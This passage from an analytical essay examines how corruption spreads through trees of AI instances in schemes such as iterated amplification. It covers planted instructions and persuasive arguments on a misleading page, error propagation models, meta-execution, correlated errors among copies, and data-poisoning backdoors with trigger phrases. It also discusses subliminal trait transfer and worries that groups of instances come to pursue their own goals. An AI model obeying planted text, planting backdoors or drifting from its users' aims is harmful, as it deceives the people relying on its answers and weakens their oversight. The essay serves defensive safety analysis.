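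The closest evidence comes from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents with ten kinds of memory system, mostly over 50 sessions. Accuracy generally fell over time even though the model's weights never changed. The paper distinguishes aging that grows as stored material accumulates from aging that follows an event, such as a change in a fact the agent had recorded. The first kind resembles the rising failure rate that would favour short-lived instances, but it occurred in the stored memory.

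One of the systems kept its entire history and searched it for relevant passages. It lost no facts, but its accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 29 to 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50, because similar entries crowded out the right ones. Another system summarised its history and lost between 22% and 88% of the facts, depending on the model. A fresh instance that opens such a store has its problems from the start. A better model does not necessarily help, since the newer GPT-6-luna lost as much accuracy as the older GPT-4o-mini in the system that searched its history. These results are a reason to clean or replace old stores, but they are little help in deciding how long an instance should work before it ends.

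If page 40 can mislead whoever reads it, an instance that reads it in its first step is in as much danger as a worker who has been on the job all day. Rodrigues and Liskov describe this for replicas by comparing two windows. The attack window A is the time an attack needs to compromise more than f replicas, and a system is safe from that attack if its window of vulnerability W is shorter than A. Frequent restarts shorten W, but they don't help when a flaw shared by all the replicas makes A very small. Similarly, if one reading of page 40 is enough to mislead an instance, a short life doesn't protect any instance that lives long enough to read it.

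Splitting the work among fresh instances can increase the number of exposures to a misleading page. Suppose page 40 bears on five subquestions and misleads 30% of its readers. A long-lived worker reads it once, so the chance that anyone is misled is 30%. If five fresh instances read it and react independently, the chance that at least one is misled is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The average number of wrong answers is 1.5 in both cases, because a misled long-lived worker gets all five wrong. Copies of the same model will probably react alike, which brings the 83% closer to 30%. The long-lived worker also keeps the page in its context, where it may do harm later. Even so, giving page 40 to fewer instances helps the city more than shortening their lives.

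Fresh instances help against attacks that need time. An attacker might spread a misleading argument over pages 40, 55 and 70 so that each page looks harmless on its own. If no instance reads all three, the argument may never take effect, just as periodic recovery can stop an intruder who needs longer than the window. Rodrigues and Liskov describe attacks in which corrupted machines behave properly until there are enough of them to attack together. An instance that ends after ten steps cannot wait that long, unless it can leave instructions in a shared store for a later one.

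A root that waits for its replies is an exception, because it outlives every other instance. If such a root in the 1,000-step example spent one extra step on each of the 100 replies, at the same 0.1% risk per step, it would have a 9.5% chance of becoming corrupted before it finished, with no other instance to outvote it.

Ought mentions a way to shorten the root's life, although it prefers to replace waiting workers. The root would write a simple program to combine the replies and could then end before any arrived. For the tram's costs, the program might only add three figures. It would be unaffected by persuasive text, but it would add a false figure of 30 million just as it would the correct one. The root would also have no chance to think about the replies or ask why a tunnel should be so cheap.

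## How corruption passes between instances that share no memory

Instances that share no memory affect one another only through the text of questions, answers and stored notes, so any corruption that spreads during a run must spread through that text. For example, the instance that read page 40 has ended, but its figure of 30 million is in a reply being passed up the tree.

### Up, down and sideways

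Whether an error survives as replies pass up the tree depends on what each parent does with them. The instance that totals the tram's costs adds three figures, so the whole error carries into its total, which is 270 million too low. If the root checks only whether the city can afford the line, and the city can afford it at both the correct and the mistaken total, the error doesn't change the root's answer.

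An error can also reach a sibling, although siblings never exchange messages. In iterated amplification, H reads each reply before asking the next subquestion, so a false price from one child can end up in the question for the next. A parent could prevent this by writing all its questions before reading any replies. But then it couldn't follow up on a surprising reply, and following up may be the best chance of finding the dropped zero.

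Corruption can pass through caches and shared notes between instances that have no parent in common. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes errors spreading through messages, shared memory and the document collections that agents search. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies agents called fabricators, which put false claims in messages and in articles that other agents later find by searching a simulated web. Corruption may also pass through any other place where one instance can write and another can read, such as a folder of temporary files, even if nobody intended it for communication.

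According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), an unsupported claim can also enter other agents' contexts, pass for evidence and gain credibility each time it reappears. If the branches on cost and on risk both take the 30 million from the cache, the root receives the same figure twice and may treat this as agreement between two sources.

### A bad answer climbing the tree

A simple model, with invented numbers and no published source, gives an idea of how often a bad answer gets to the top. Suppose every question has b subquestions and the tree has d levels below the root, so that there are bᵈ instances at the bottom (the leaves). Each leaf is corrupted with probability p, and a corrupted answer corrupts the parent that reads it with probability a. If all these events are independent, a corruption at one leaf reaches the root with probability aᵈ. The expected number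 of leaf corruptions that reach the root is

p × bᵈ × aᵈ = p(ab)ᵈ

With b = 3, d = 6 and p = 1%, the tree has 729 leaves, of which about seven are corrupted on average. If a is 0.2, each corrupted leaf has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of reaching the root, and the expected number that do is 0.0005. If a is 0.5, the chance for each is 1 in 64 and the expected number is 0.11.

| Chance a that a bad answer corrupts its parent | ab | Expected number reaching the root, 3 levels | Expected number reaching the root, 6 levels | Chance that at least one does, 6 levels |
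|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.20 | 3.9 | 96% |

Adding levels makes the root safer if ab is less than 1 and less safe if ab is greater than 1. With three subquestions per question (b = 3), the threshold is a = 1/3.

A narrow, deep tree lets fewer corruptions reach the root than a broad, shallow one with the same number of leaves, because each bad answer has to get past more readers. If each question had nine subquestions, the tree would reach 729 leaves in three levels, and with a = 0.5 the expected number of corruptions reaching the root would be 0.91 instead of 0.11. But the deeper tree needs more handoffs, and each one can lose information the root needed.

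The formula counts only corruption that starts at the leaves. If every instance, including the root, has the same 1% chance of going wrong by itself, the expected number of corruptions at the root is 0.024 for a = 0.2 and 0.32 for a = 0.5. At a = 0.2, the root's own 1% makes up about 40% of the total, and the 729 leaves together contribute 2%. So if parents are good at rejecting bad answers, most of the remaining danger is near the top of the tree, and extra checks help more there.

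*a* depends on the type of corruption. When a parent only adds figures, *a* is close to 1 for a wrong number and close to 0 for a persuasive argument. When a parent reads free text and forms a judgement, it may catch the wrong number but may be persuaded by the argument. The independence assumption is also optimistic for copies of one model.

### How errors spread among language-model agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured a quantity close to *a*. They planted one false claim, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the instructions of a group's first agent and counted how many agents adopted it. An agent counted as adopting the claim if its output stated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim to reject it.

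To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t, and use the equation

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product runs over all agents j whose messages agent i receives. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, where δ is the rate at which they drop it. The second covers agents that newly adopt it, where β is the chance that one message from an affected agent causes this. The fitted β was 0.37 in groups where every agent messages every other, 0.67 in groups organised around a central agent and 0.92 in chains. The fitted δ was never above 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim after adopting it.

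In this model, a small error grows at first if βρ(A) > δ. A is the table of who receives messages from whom, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections feed back on themselves. In a tree where text only moves upwards, no message can return to its sender, so ρ(A) is zero and this kind of growth cannot happen. A bad answer can move up the tree only once, and the danger comes from the large number of leaves where one can start.

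If β is a reasonable proxy for a, the results are unfavorable for trees, since all the fitted values are above 1/3. But the agents may have had little reason to doubt an ordinary-looking notice, and a parent that compares three replies might be harder to mislead.

The claim spread at different speeds in the six software frameworks tested, but in five of them every agent had adopted it by the end, even though some of these groups included an agent to review the others' work. In the two frameworks with a central agent, the infection rate was 100% when the error began with that agent. When it began with a worker, the rate was 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. This agrees with the risk the model shows at the top of the tree. A root that waits for its replies looks even riskier, since it is the central agent of its tree.

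The amount of work that already relied on an error rose from one round when the correction came at the second message step to 3.9 rounds when it came at the sixth. A tree that checks the tunnel figure before totalling the costs has to replace only one answer, but a tree that checks the root's recommendation instead may have to redo everything on the path from page 40.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found nearly the opposite. They arranged language models in 250 chains of two and 250 of three and asked about ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an improved one. A scoring method split each answer into single claims and compared them with reference facts. Over three agents, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, on a scale from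 0 to 1 where lower is better.

Part of this improvement probably comes from the choice of models. The average for each model matches the average for one position in the chain, so it seems GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama-3-70B always went last in the chains of three. Llama had the lowest scores anyway. A smaller comparison is more informative because it varied the order. When GPT-5.3 went last, it scored 0.326 or 0.338, depending on which model went first, compared with about 0.42 when it went first and had no earlier answers to read. So reading earlier answers seems to have helped, but by roughly 0.08 to 0.09 instead of 0.15.

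Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed the same | 21.3% |
| It became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| It changed its meaning | 1.6% |

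Counting only the claims that stayed the same or became worse gives a rough value of 0.29 for *a*. Counting every false claim that survived in some form gives about 0.50. With three subquestions per question, the dividing line falls between these values, so the results don't show whether depth would help.

These corrections lowered accuracy slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents, partly because the agents also deleted or spoiled some correct claims. The agents had an easier job than a parent in a tree, since each answered the same question as the agent before it and could check every claim against its own knowledge. A parent that adds up tram costs, by contrast, has not tried to price the tunnel itself. Jamshidi and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs, so their results are better evidence about accidental errors such as a dropped zero than about deliberate attacks. The experiment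 with the planted notice is probably the better guide to false claims that agents can't check.

The harm a faulty agent does also depends on how the group is organised. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are now old models. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserted errors directly into its messages. Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems, where all agents talk to one another, and 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent reports to the next.

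An amplification tree is a hierarchy, but it may not share this advantage. Huang and colleagues attribute the small loss to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same subtask. In the tram tree, the three children of the cost instance do different subtasks, so the path from page 40 to the root looks more like a chain. The faulty agent in the hierarchical systems was also always a debater or problem-solver, never the judge or critic that produced the final result, and a faulty judge might have done much more damage.

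The damage also depended on the task. One faulty agent reduced performance by 22.6% in writing code but only 4.7% in translation, perhaps because one wrong line can break a program while one wrong word leaves most of a translation intact. A sum of costs is more like a program in this respect. Huang and colleagues also tried encouraging every agent to challenge the messages it receives and adding an inspector to review and correct messages. Together, these remedies recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems. In the model, both remedies lower a without shortening any agent's lifetime.

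Removing connections may also help. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites research in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while keeping useful information. The paper also distinguishes between receiving a claim, using it, sending it on and correcting it. A single number such as *a* doesn't capture these differences. For example, the cost instance might distrust the tunnel figure and leave it out of its total, but still mention it to the root.

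### Messages that survive because they spread

The model gives every bad answer the same chance of passing, but some are more convincing than others. Suppose that 99% of bad answers corrupt their parent with probability 0.2, while the other 1% do so with probability 0.9. In the tree with 729 leaves, the expected number of corruptions reaching the root rises from 0.0005 to 0.039, more than eighty times as many. About 99% of these come from the more persuasive answers, even though such answers were rare at the leaves. No instance has to intend this, because each level filters out more of the less persuasive answers.

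Christiano has raised a similar worry about groups of cooperative instances. Even if every member is trying to help, the group puts selection pressure on the patterns of thought and behaviour that pass through it, and such a pattern might eventually pursue goals of its own. He thinks this can probably be solved by making the whole group more reliable and harder to attack, but says the tools for analysing it are missing.

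He also describes how a group can go wrong without any bad message. One instance works out what the user wants, and another works out how best to satisfy those wants. Each step looks innocent, but together they may produce a system that pursues its own idea of what the user wants and no longer responds to the user. Replacing instances doesn't help, since none of them is corrupted. Christiano concludes that the people in the tree need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, as well as being sensible.

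The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a concrete example of the worry about selection. An instance far down in an HCH tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. If the argument persuades the instances above to pass it on, it moves up the tree whether or not it is true. A very large tree produces many such messages competing for the attention of the instances above, so the one that reaches the top may be the most contagious of an enormous number. The "universal answer" that cousin_it described would be the extreme case, a text that every reader passes on unchanged.

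Wentworth made this argument while comparing HCH with human bureaucracies. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, questioned the comparison because the members of an HCH tree share the same values and can be copied freely, while people in real organisations have different interests and are expensive to employ. Economic theories usually attribute inefficiency in organisations to conflicts of interest, so much of the trouble might disappear in a tree of copies. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing. He added that well-meaning people still tend to hide evidence against their own answers, and that an answer spreads more easily when the evidence against it is hidden.

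Wei Dai seems right that we can learn little about copies of one person from experience with companies. But the argument about selection doesn't depend on that experience, because it requires only a large supply of messages and readers who find some false ones more convincing than true ones. It is harder to say whether such selection would ruin an actual tree, because nobody in the discussion had an estimate of how often these false messages arise or how well they survive.

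One commenter suggested that HCH is especially vulnerable because its members cannot check their ideas against the world, and asked whether people in a science laboratory would do better. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if they could run experiments. For the tram tree, this would mean asking a builder for a quotation, which no argument on page 40 can change. Another commenter proposed devoting 90% or 99% of the work in a tree to supervising the rest. Wentworth objected that the tree would have to do this supervision itself, and that doing so is about as hard as alignment. The objection is fair for the general case, but some checks, such as rechecking the tunnel price, are much simpler and don't require a theory of persuasion.

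### Security amplification

*Security amplification* means combining instances into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano's main defense against attacks is to show each instance too little of the input to contain one. He treats attacks separately from occasional random failures, which voting can handle.

The plan depends on a measure of how complex a question is. Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random, and writes μ(Q) for the probability that he picks Q. The complexity of Q is then

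k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A question he would pick once in a thousand tries has about 10 bits of complexity, and one he would pick once in a million tries has about 20.

Suppose the simplest attack on an individual has complexity kᴬ, and instances can split any question into simpler ones until they reach a basic level of complexity, k⁰. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, the tree can break every dangerous question into harmless pieces. An attacker then needs a more complex input to harm the group than to harm an individual. Christiano hopes to repeat the process, building groups out of groups until the simplest remaining attack is too complex for anyone to find.

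For this to work, subquestions have to be simpler than the questions they come from. Half of the time, Christiano's imagined procedure picks a question by first picking another one at random and then choosing one of its subquestions. If each question has N subquestions, and Q′ can arise from the parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

μ(Q′) > [μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …] / 2N

If no parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of the sum in the brackets, Q′ is more probable than any of its parents and therefore less complex. The 2 is there because he uses this method half of the time, and the N because he chooses one of N subquestions. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32. Someone who sees only the subquestion must have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent, so the subquestion has to omit about five bits of information about that parent.

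In the tram case, the subquestion "What does a kilometre of tunnel through clay usually cost?" could come from thousands of projects, so it leaves out much of its parent question. "Is the estimate on page 40 of the city's tram report correct?" could come from very few questions and is hardly simpler than its parent.

Only the bits dropped beyond five are guaranteed to reduce complexity. If each subquestion drops six bits, complexity is guaranteed to fall by one bit per level, and a question of 40 bits needs 14 levels to get down to 26. If each subquestion drops ten bits, three levels are enough. A tree with 16 branches per question has 4,096 leaves after three levels and about 7 × 10¹⁶ after 14, so the computation required depends heavily on how much the instances can leave out.

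Christiano then asks how simple a question must be before he would trust a person with it. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds in a 40-hour week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by picking questions at random. It therefore seems feasible to test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He would feel fairly safe with 10⁸ possible questions (about 27 bits) and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but he is not sure where in between attacks would begin.

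These figures are guesses, and Christiano says his definition of complexity cannot be the right one. Even a test that finds no failures could still miss some, because a question with a probability of exactly one in 10⁸ has only a 63% chance of appearing in 10⁸ random picks. An attacker who finds a question the testers missed can use it every time. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect that narrow questions are safer and suggests how narrow they may need to be.

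### The magic phrase

*Meta-execution* is Christiano's proposal for splitting the input as well as the question. An instance receives pointers to parts of the input and can ask other instances about those parts without opening them itself. Donovan asked in a forum question, *What does “meta-execution without indirection” look like?*, whether splitting questions mainly makes a group more capable, while the pointers are what make it more secure.

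Christiano's simplest test case is a person who fails badly whenever he reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", or even thinks of it. Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can filter out the phrase. Under meta-execution, the person receives a message such as "the sentence with list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer. Separate copies of him each look at one word and answer questions about it. Other copies combine the answers into a description of what the sentence means, for example that someone is not doing a certain activity, with another pointer standing for the activity. Together, the copies can work out the meaning without any of them seeing the whole phrase.

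A copy might still produce the phrase by accident while writing to another. Christiano suggests that copies vary their wording at random so that an attacker cannot force a particular unusual phrase to appear. The attacker then has to arrange a situation in which the group is likely to say the phrase despite its precautions, which is probably much harder than writing it on page 40. In a long computation the phrase may occasionally come up by chance, but a vote can deal with such random failures.

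If page 40 contains an instruction to recommend a certain contractor, the copies that read it in pieces may report that "this sentence tells the reader to prefer [company]". The instance above then learns that the report contains an instruction but doesn't receive the instruction itself. The dropped zero in "30 million" still gets through, because each copy can read and report "30" and "million" correctly.

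Splitting sentences into words doesn't help much against an argument that is convincing but wrong, since somebody still has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano would have instances judge the steps abstractly, by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b]. If one step is misleading, other instances can split it further. The difficult case is an argument that still convinces a reader when he examines how he judged it, and at every further level of examination. More rounds of security amplification would not make such an argument harder to find. Christiano has trouble imagining a plainly wrong argument with this property, and he isn't sure that an argument that passed all these checks should be called unreasonable.

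Some judgements may also rest on an intuition that a person cannot explain or break into parts. For these, he suggests asking the same question in many variants and treating each reaction as one piece of evidence. That would help if the weakness depends on a particular wording, but not if the intuition itself is wrong.

Christiano later wrote in a note that he still finds the general approach plausible, but that meta-execution clearly cannot work by itself. Even if it did work, it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, and training could introduce new ones into the model. Some skills would also disappear, because nobody can translate a sentence well without seeing all of it.

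### Fresh instances with too much to read

Descriptions of amplification trees often combine two separate protections, which are giving each instance a short life and showing it only a small part of the work. The short life limits how long an instance stays corrupted. Restricting what instances read limits which of them see the corrupting text at all. A fresh instance that receives the full transcript of its predecessor's work starts with nearly everything that misled the predecessor. This happened to the agents in the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues, where each agent read every earlier answer.

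In the tram tree, page 40 may again mislead 30% of the instances that read it. If all thirteen instances are fresh but receive the whole report, the page then misleads 3.9 of them on average. If only one instance receives the page, the average is 0.3, plus any others misled by the answers they receive.

Answers can also be narrow. If the reply about the tunnel must be a whole number of millions between 1 and 1,000, a tester could try all thousand values to see whether any makes the parent misbehave, which would be impossible for two sentences of free text. Allowing only a number blocks most attacks, much as the special form of the messages does in Ostrovsky and Yung's network. But the reply can still be 30, and the instance that read page 40 can no longer warn that the price looks suspiciously low.

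## Every fresh copy starts from the same weights

Showing an instance less of the input lowers the chance that an attack reaches it. If an attack still gets through, the tree relies on ending that instance and giving the next question to a fresh one. This works only if the fresh instance starts in a good state. Copies of a language model share their weights and usually their fixed instructions, so any weakness in those weights or instructions returns with every restart.

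### Ten copies and one argument

Christiano describes two ways a cooperative person might turn against his group. On one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The group can cope with that if the urges are independent, because two of three copies would feel it together on only about three days in a trillion. But a clever argument might also convince him to sabotage the work, and if ten copies of him read that argument, all ten would be convinced.

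Castro and Liskov similarly warn that if replica failures are strongly correlated, the failure of more than f replicas may be no less likely than the failure of one, which would make replication of little use.

Suppose again that page 40 has a 30% chance of misleading a reader. If each reading errs independently, a majority of five readers will be wrong only 16% of the time. But the 30% could instead mean that three in ten pages of this kind mislead the model every time and the rest never do, in which case a majority of five will be wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single reader.

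Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. They ran up to 30 copies of each of 13 open models on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Their measure of correlation is

ρ = Var(pₖ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

where pₖ is the chance that one copy answers question k correctly, and p̄ is the average of pₖ over all questions. If every question is the same gamble, pₖ doesn't vary and ρ is 0. If the copies always succeed or fail together, every pₖ is 0 or 1 and ρ is 1. A group of N copies is then worth

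N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The average ρ was 0.78, which makes five copies worth about 1.2 independent ones and even an unlimited number worth less than 1.3.

Going from two copies to 30 improved the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. With enough copies, the vote goes to the answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, adding copies only makes a wrong result more certain.

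The same experiments included rough numerical estimates, a task closer to estimating the cost of a tunnel. About 87% of the squared error came from a bias that all copies of a model shared on a given question, so averaging their estimates reduced the error by only about 6%.

These models were fairly small, with at most 20 billion parameters, and most of them had to answer before explaining. The two that reasoned first had a lower ρ (0.66 on average, against 0.81 for the others) and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points when the number of copies rose from one to 30. Larger reasoning models may therefore benefit more from voting. But Fortuna and Bertalanič used ordinary questions. An attacker would look for a page that misleads nearly every copy, and voting would not help against that.

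Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models in one collection and 71 in another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. If that trend continues, better models will be worse at catching one another's mistakes.

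### An attacker who can start over

A restart clears away whatever an attack did to an instance, but it also clears any memory that the attack took place. Suppose a dishonest contractor keeps sending the city new versions of page 40, each with a 1% chance of misleading whoever reads it. If a fresh instance reads each version, at least one attempt succeeds with a probability of 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A long-lived worker might become suspicious at the tenth odd page about the same tunnel, and by then the contractor would have had only a 10% chance of success. (The numbers are invented, and the argument is reasoning rather than an experimental result.)

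Because the target never changes, the contractor can also rule out each approach that fails and try another. If the model is publicly available, he can rehearse on his own copy and send the city only the version that works. Then even a long-lived worker would see no repeated attempts.

An ordinary program could detect repetition by logging submitted pages and raising an alarm when many similar ones arrive, so this doesn't require an instance with a memory. The program would miss pages that make the same argument in different words, which a reader with a memory might recognise.

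The classical defense against repeated attacks is to randomize the software at each restart. Castro and Liskov consider this weak protection unless periodic recovery also limits the attacker's time. They also suggest restricting what a replica will do for its clients after a recovery finds its data corrupt. The city could similarly restrict later readers of a suspicious page to returning only a number.

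Time limits matter less in a tree, since an attacker prepares his page before the instance that will read it exists. Variation helps because he cannot know which version will read the page. Suppose his page works on 20% of the possible versions. If the city always uses the same version, he can tailor the page to it and succeed every time. If the city picks a version at random, he succeeds 20% of the time, and if five randomly chosen versions vote, he succeeds about 6% of the time.

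The vote helps here because the page now fools some readers and not others. But if the page works on 80% of versions, a vote among five readers raises the attacker's chance of success to 94%. Variation therefore protects against attacks that depend on a detail of the target, but adding a vote helps the attacker when the attack works on most versions.

### What can differ between copies

The wording of the question is the cheapest thing to vary. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, compared two kinds of three-way vote on yes/no questions. In one, a single model answered three different readings of the question. In the other, three different models answered the same reading. They scored each vote against its best single member:

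| | GPT models | LLaMA models |
|---|---|---|
| One model, three readings | 1.4 points below | 11.1 points above |
| Three models, one reading | 3.7 points below | 10.5 points below |

Varied readings did better in both families, but the large LLaMA gain is hard to interpret. One of the three LLaMA models scored only 7% to 15% on single readings of yes/no questions, and the other two mostly scored below 50%, so they probably often failed to give a clear answer. The models are also old, and the strongest, GPT-4, did worse with varied readings than with the original question on two of the three datasets.

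Rewording can help when a weakness depends on a particular phrase, as with Christiano's person who fails when he reads "not playing solitaire", but it doesn't correct a false belief that the model holds however the question is worded. Sampling the model more randomly is no substitute for rewording. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the randomness of one model's answers, its copies agreed less often, but the vote was no more accurate because the additional answers were spread over different mistakes.

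Different instructions can change what an instance reads and looks for. One instance could estimate the tunnel's cost from its length and the type of ground without seeing page 40. Another could check the arithmetic on that page, and a third could look for passages that tell the reader what to do. The first would probably catch the dropped zero, and the third might catch an attack. Castro and Liskov similarly suggest running replicas with different configurations. But all three instances depend on the same knowledge of tunnel prices, so if the model has learned a false price, the first instance will confirm the false figure on page 40.

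Using a different base model adds more independence because its weights come from separate training, but errors can still overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. By the formula above, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of this overlap may arise because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But two other datasets gave similar values, as did different prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls randomness).

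*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the majority often outvoted it.

| Panel of different models | Worth in independent votes | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best member |
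|---|---|---|---|
| Best group of five, mixed questions (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 2.0 | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| Nine, first set of sentence pairs (Kohli) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Nine, second set of sentence pairs (Kohli) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Nine, choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Fifteen, Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | not given | 84.3% | 90.5% |

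Different models are clearly better than copies, since five copies of one model were worth at most 1.4 votes. But with all except one of these panels, the city would have got more accurate answers by asking the best model alone, and in that one the difference was negligible. These experiments don't show whether a panel is safer, because none of them included an attacker. A page written to mislead one model may not mislead another, even if the two share many ordinary mistakes.

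The developer's name is also a poor guide to which models make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing one judge's verdict with a second stage's gained 10 points when their errors were least similar and 3 points when they were most similar. This comparison covers only six arrangements, but it suggests that the city should test candidate models on known cases and choose those whose mistakes overlap least.

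Rosales and Miret cite 1989 work on fault-tolerant software by Littlewood and Miller, who showed that deliberately different design decisions can lead to failures that offset one another. Developing systems independently does not, on average, achieve this.

### When the tree's answers become its weights

Copies and variants can at least start each run from weights that the previous run didn't change. Distillation removes this protection. Suppose the tree wrongly answers that the tram tunnel will cost 30 million, and this answer goes into the training data for X, the model that iterated amplification trains to imitate the tree. X now gives the false price directly, without having read page 40. In the next round, every instance in the tree is a copy of the new X. An instance that asks another to check the price is asking one that has learned the same mistake, and the answer they agree on also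 becomes training data.

An intruder who controls one of Castro and Liskov's replicas can't alter the read-only memory it restarts from. Distillation is like letting the replicas rewrite that memory after every round and then restarting them all from the new version.

A rough model shows when the damage builds up. Let eₙ be the share of X's answers that are corrupt after round n. In the next round, each question draws on b answers from X, and each corrupt one spoils the result with probability a. If a further share u goes wrong for other reasons, then, as long as e is small,

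eₙ₊₁ = ab × eₙ + u

With b = 3 and u = 0.1%, the share settles at 0.25% if a is 0.2. If a is 0.5, it reaches about 11% after ten rounds. The threshold, ab = 1, is the same as for errors passed up a single tree, because each round of distillation adds one level of splitting. Unlike errors in a single tree, which affect only the question at hand, these errors remain in the weights and affect every later question.

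Training can also undo a mistake. If the next tree works out the tunnel's price from the costs of labour and concrete and gets 300 million, X learns the correct figure and stops giving the false one. This works only if X still has enough correct knowledge to contradict the mistake. Errors that have no consequences elsewhere, such as a slight preference for one contractor, are less likely to be contradicted.

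HCH avoids corruption through distillation because it is defined by perfect imitation of Hugh and has no training step. It still has the other two problems, because every copy of Hugh would fall for the same argument and none would remember having met it before. A tree that runs on a fixed model also avoids this corruption, unless somebody later trains a model on its transcripts.

### How little bad data it takes

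One false tunnel price among a million training answers probably does little harm, but a few hundred that all push in the same direction may be enough to do some. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger. Here, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

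The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that is closer to distillation. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mostly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

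A low error rate may therefore not be reassuring in a tree. If an attack corrupts 25,000 answers in a round and a filter removes 99% of them, 250 remain. The comparison has limits, since Souly and colleagues wrote their documents to teach one simple behaviour, and scattered honest mistakes wouldn't reinforce one another in this way. Errors could do so if many instances read the same planted page, or if a cache returned the same false answer hundreds of times.

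### Traits in harmless-looking data

Training data can also carry corruption without containing anything false or suspicious. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original experiment and repeats part of it. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes anything that mentions the trait or breaks the format. A "student" model that started from the same weights as the teacher then trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists, while a control student trains on lists from a teacher without the instruction. Both students then answer questions about their favourite animal.

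The reproduction confirmed the effect for Qwen2.5-7B and also found it for politicians. In one case, the control student named Donald Trump in 0.06% of its answers, while the other student named him in 78%. But the effect varied widely. Students named some animals less often after training, and another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

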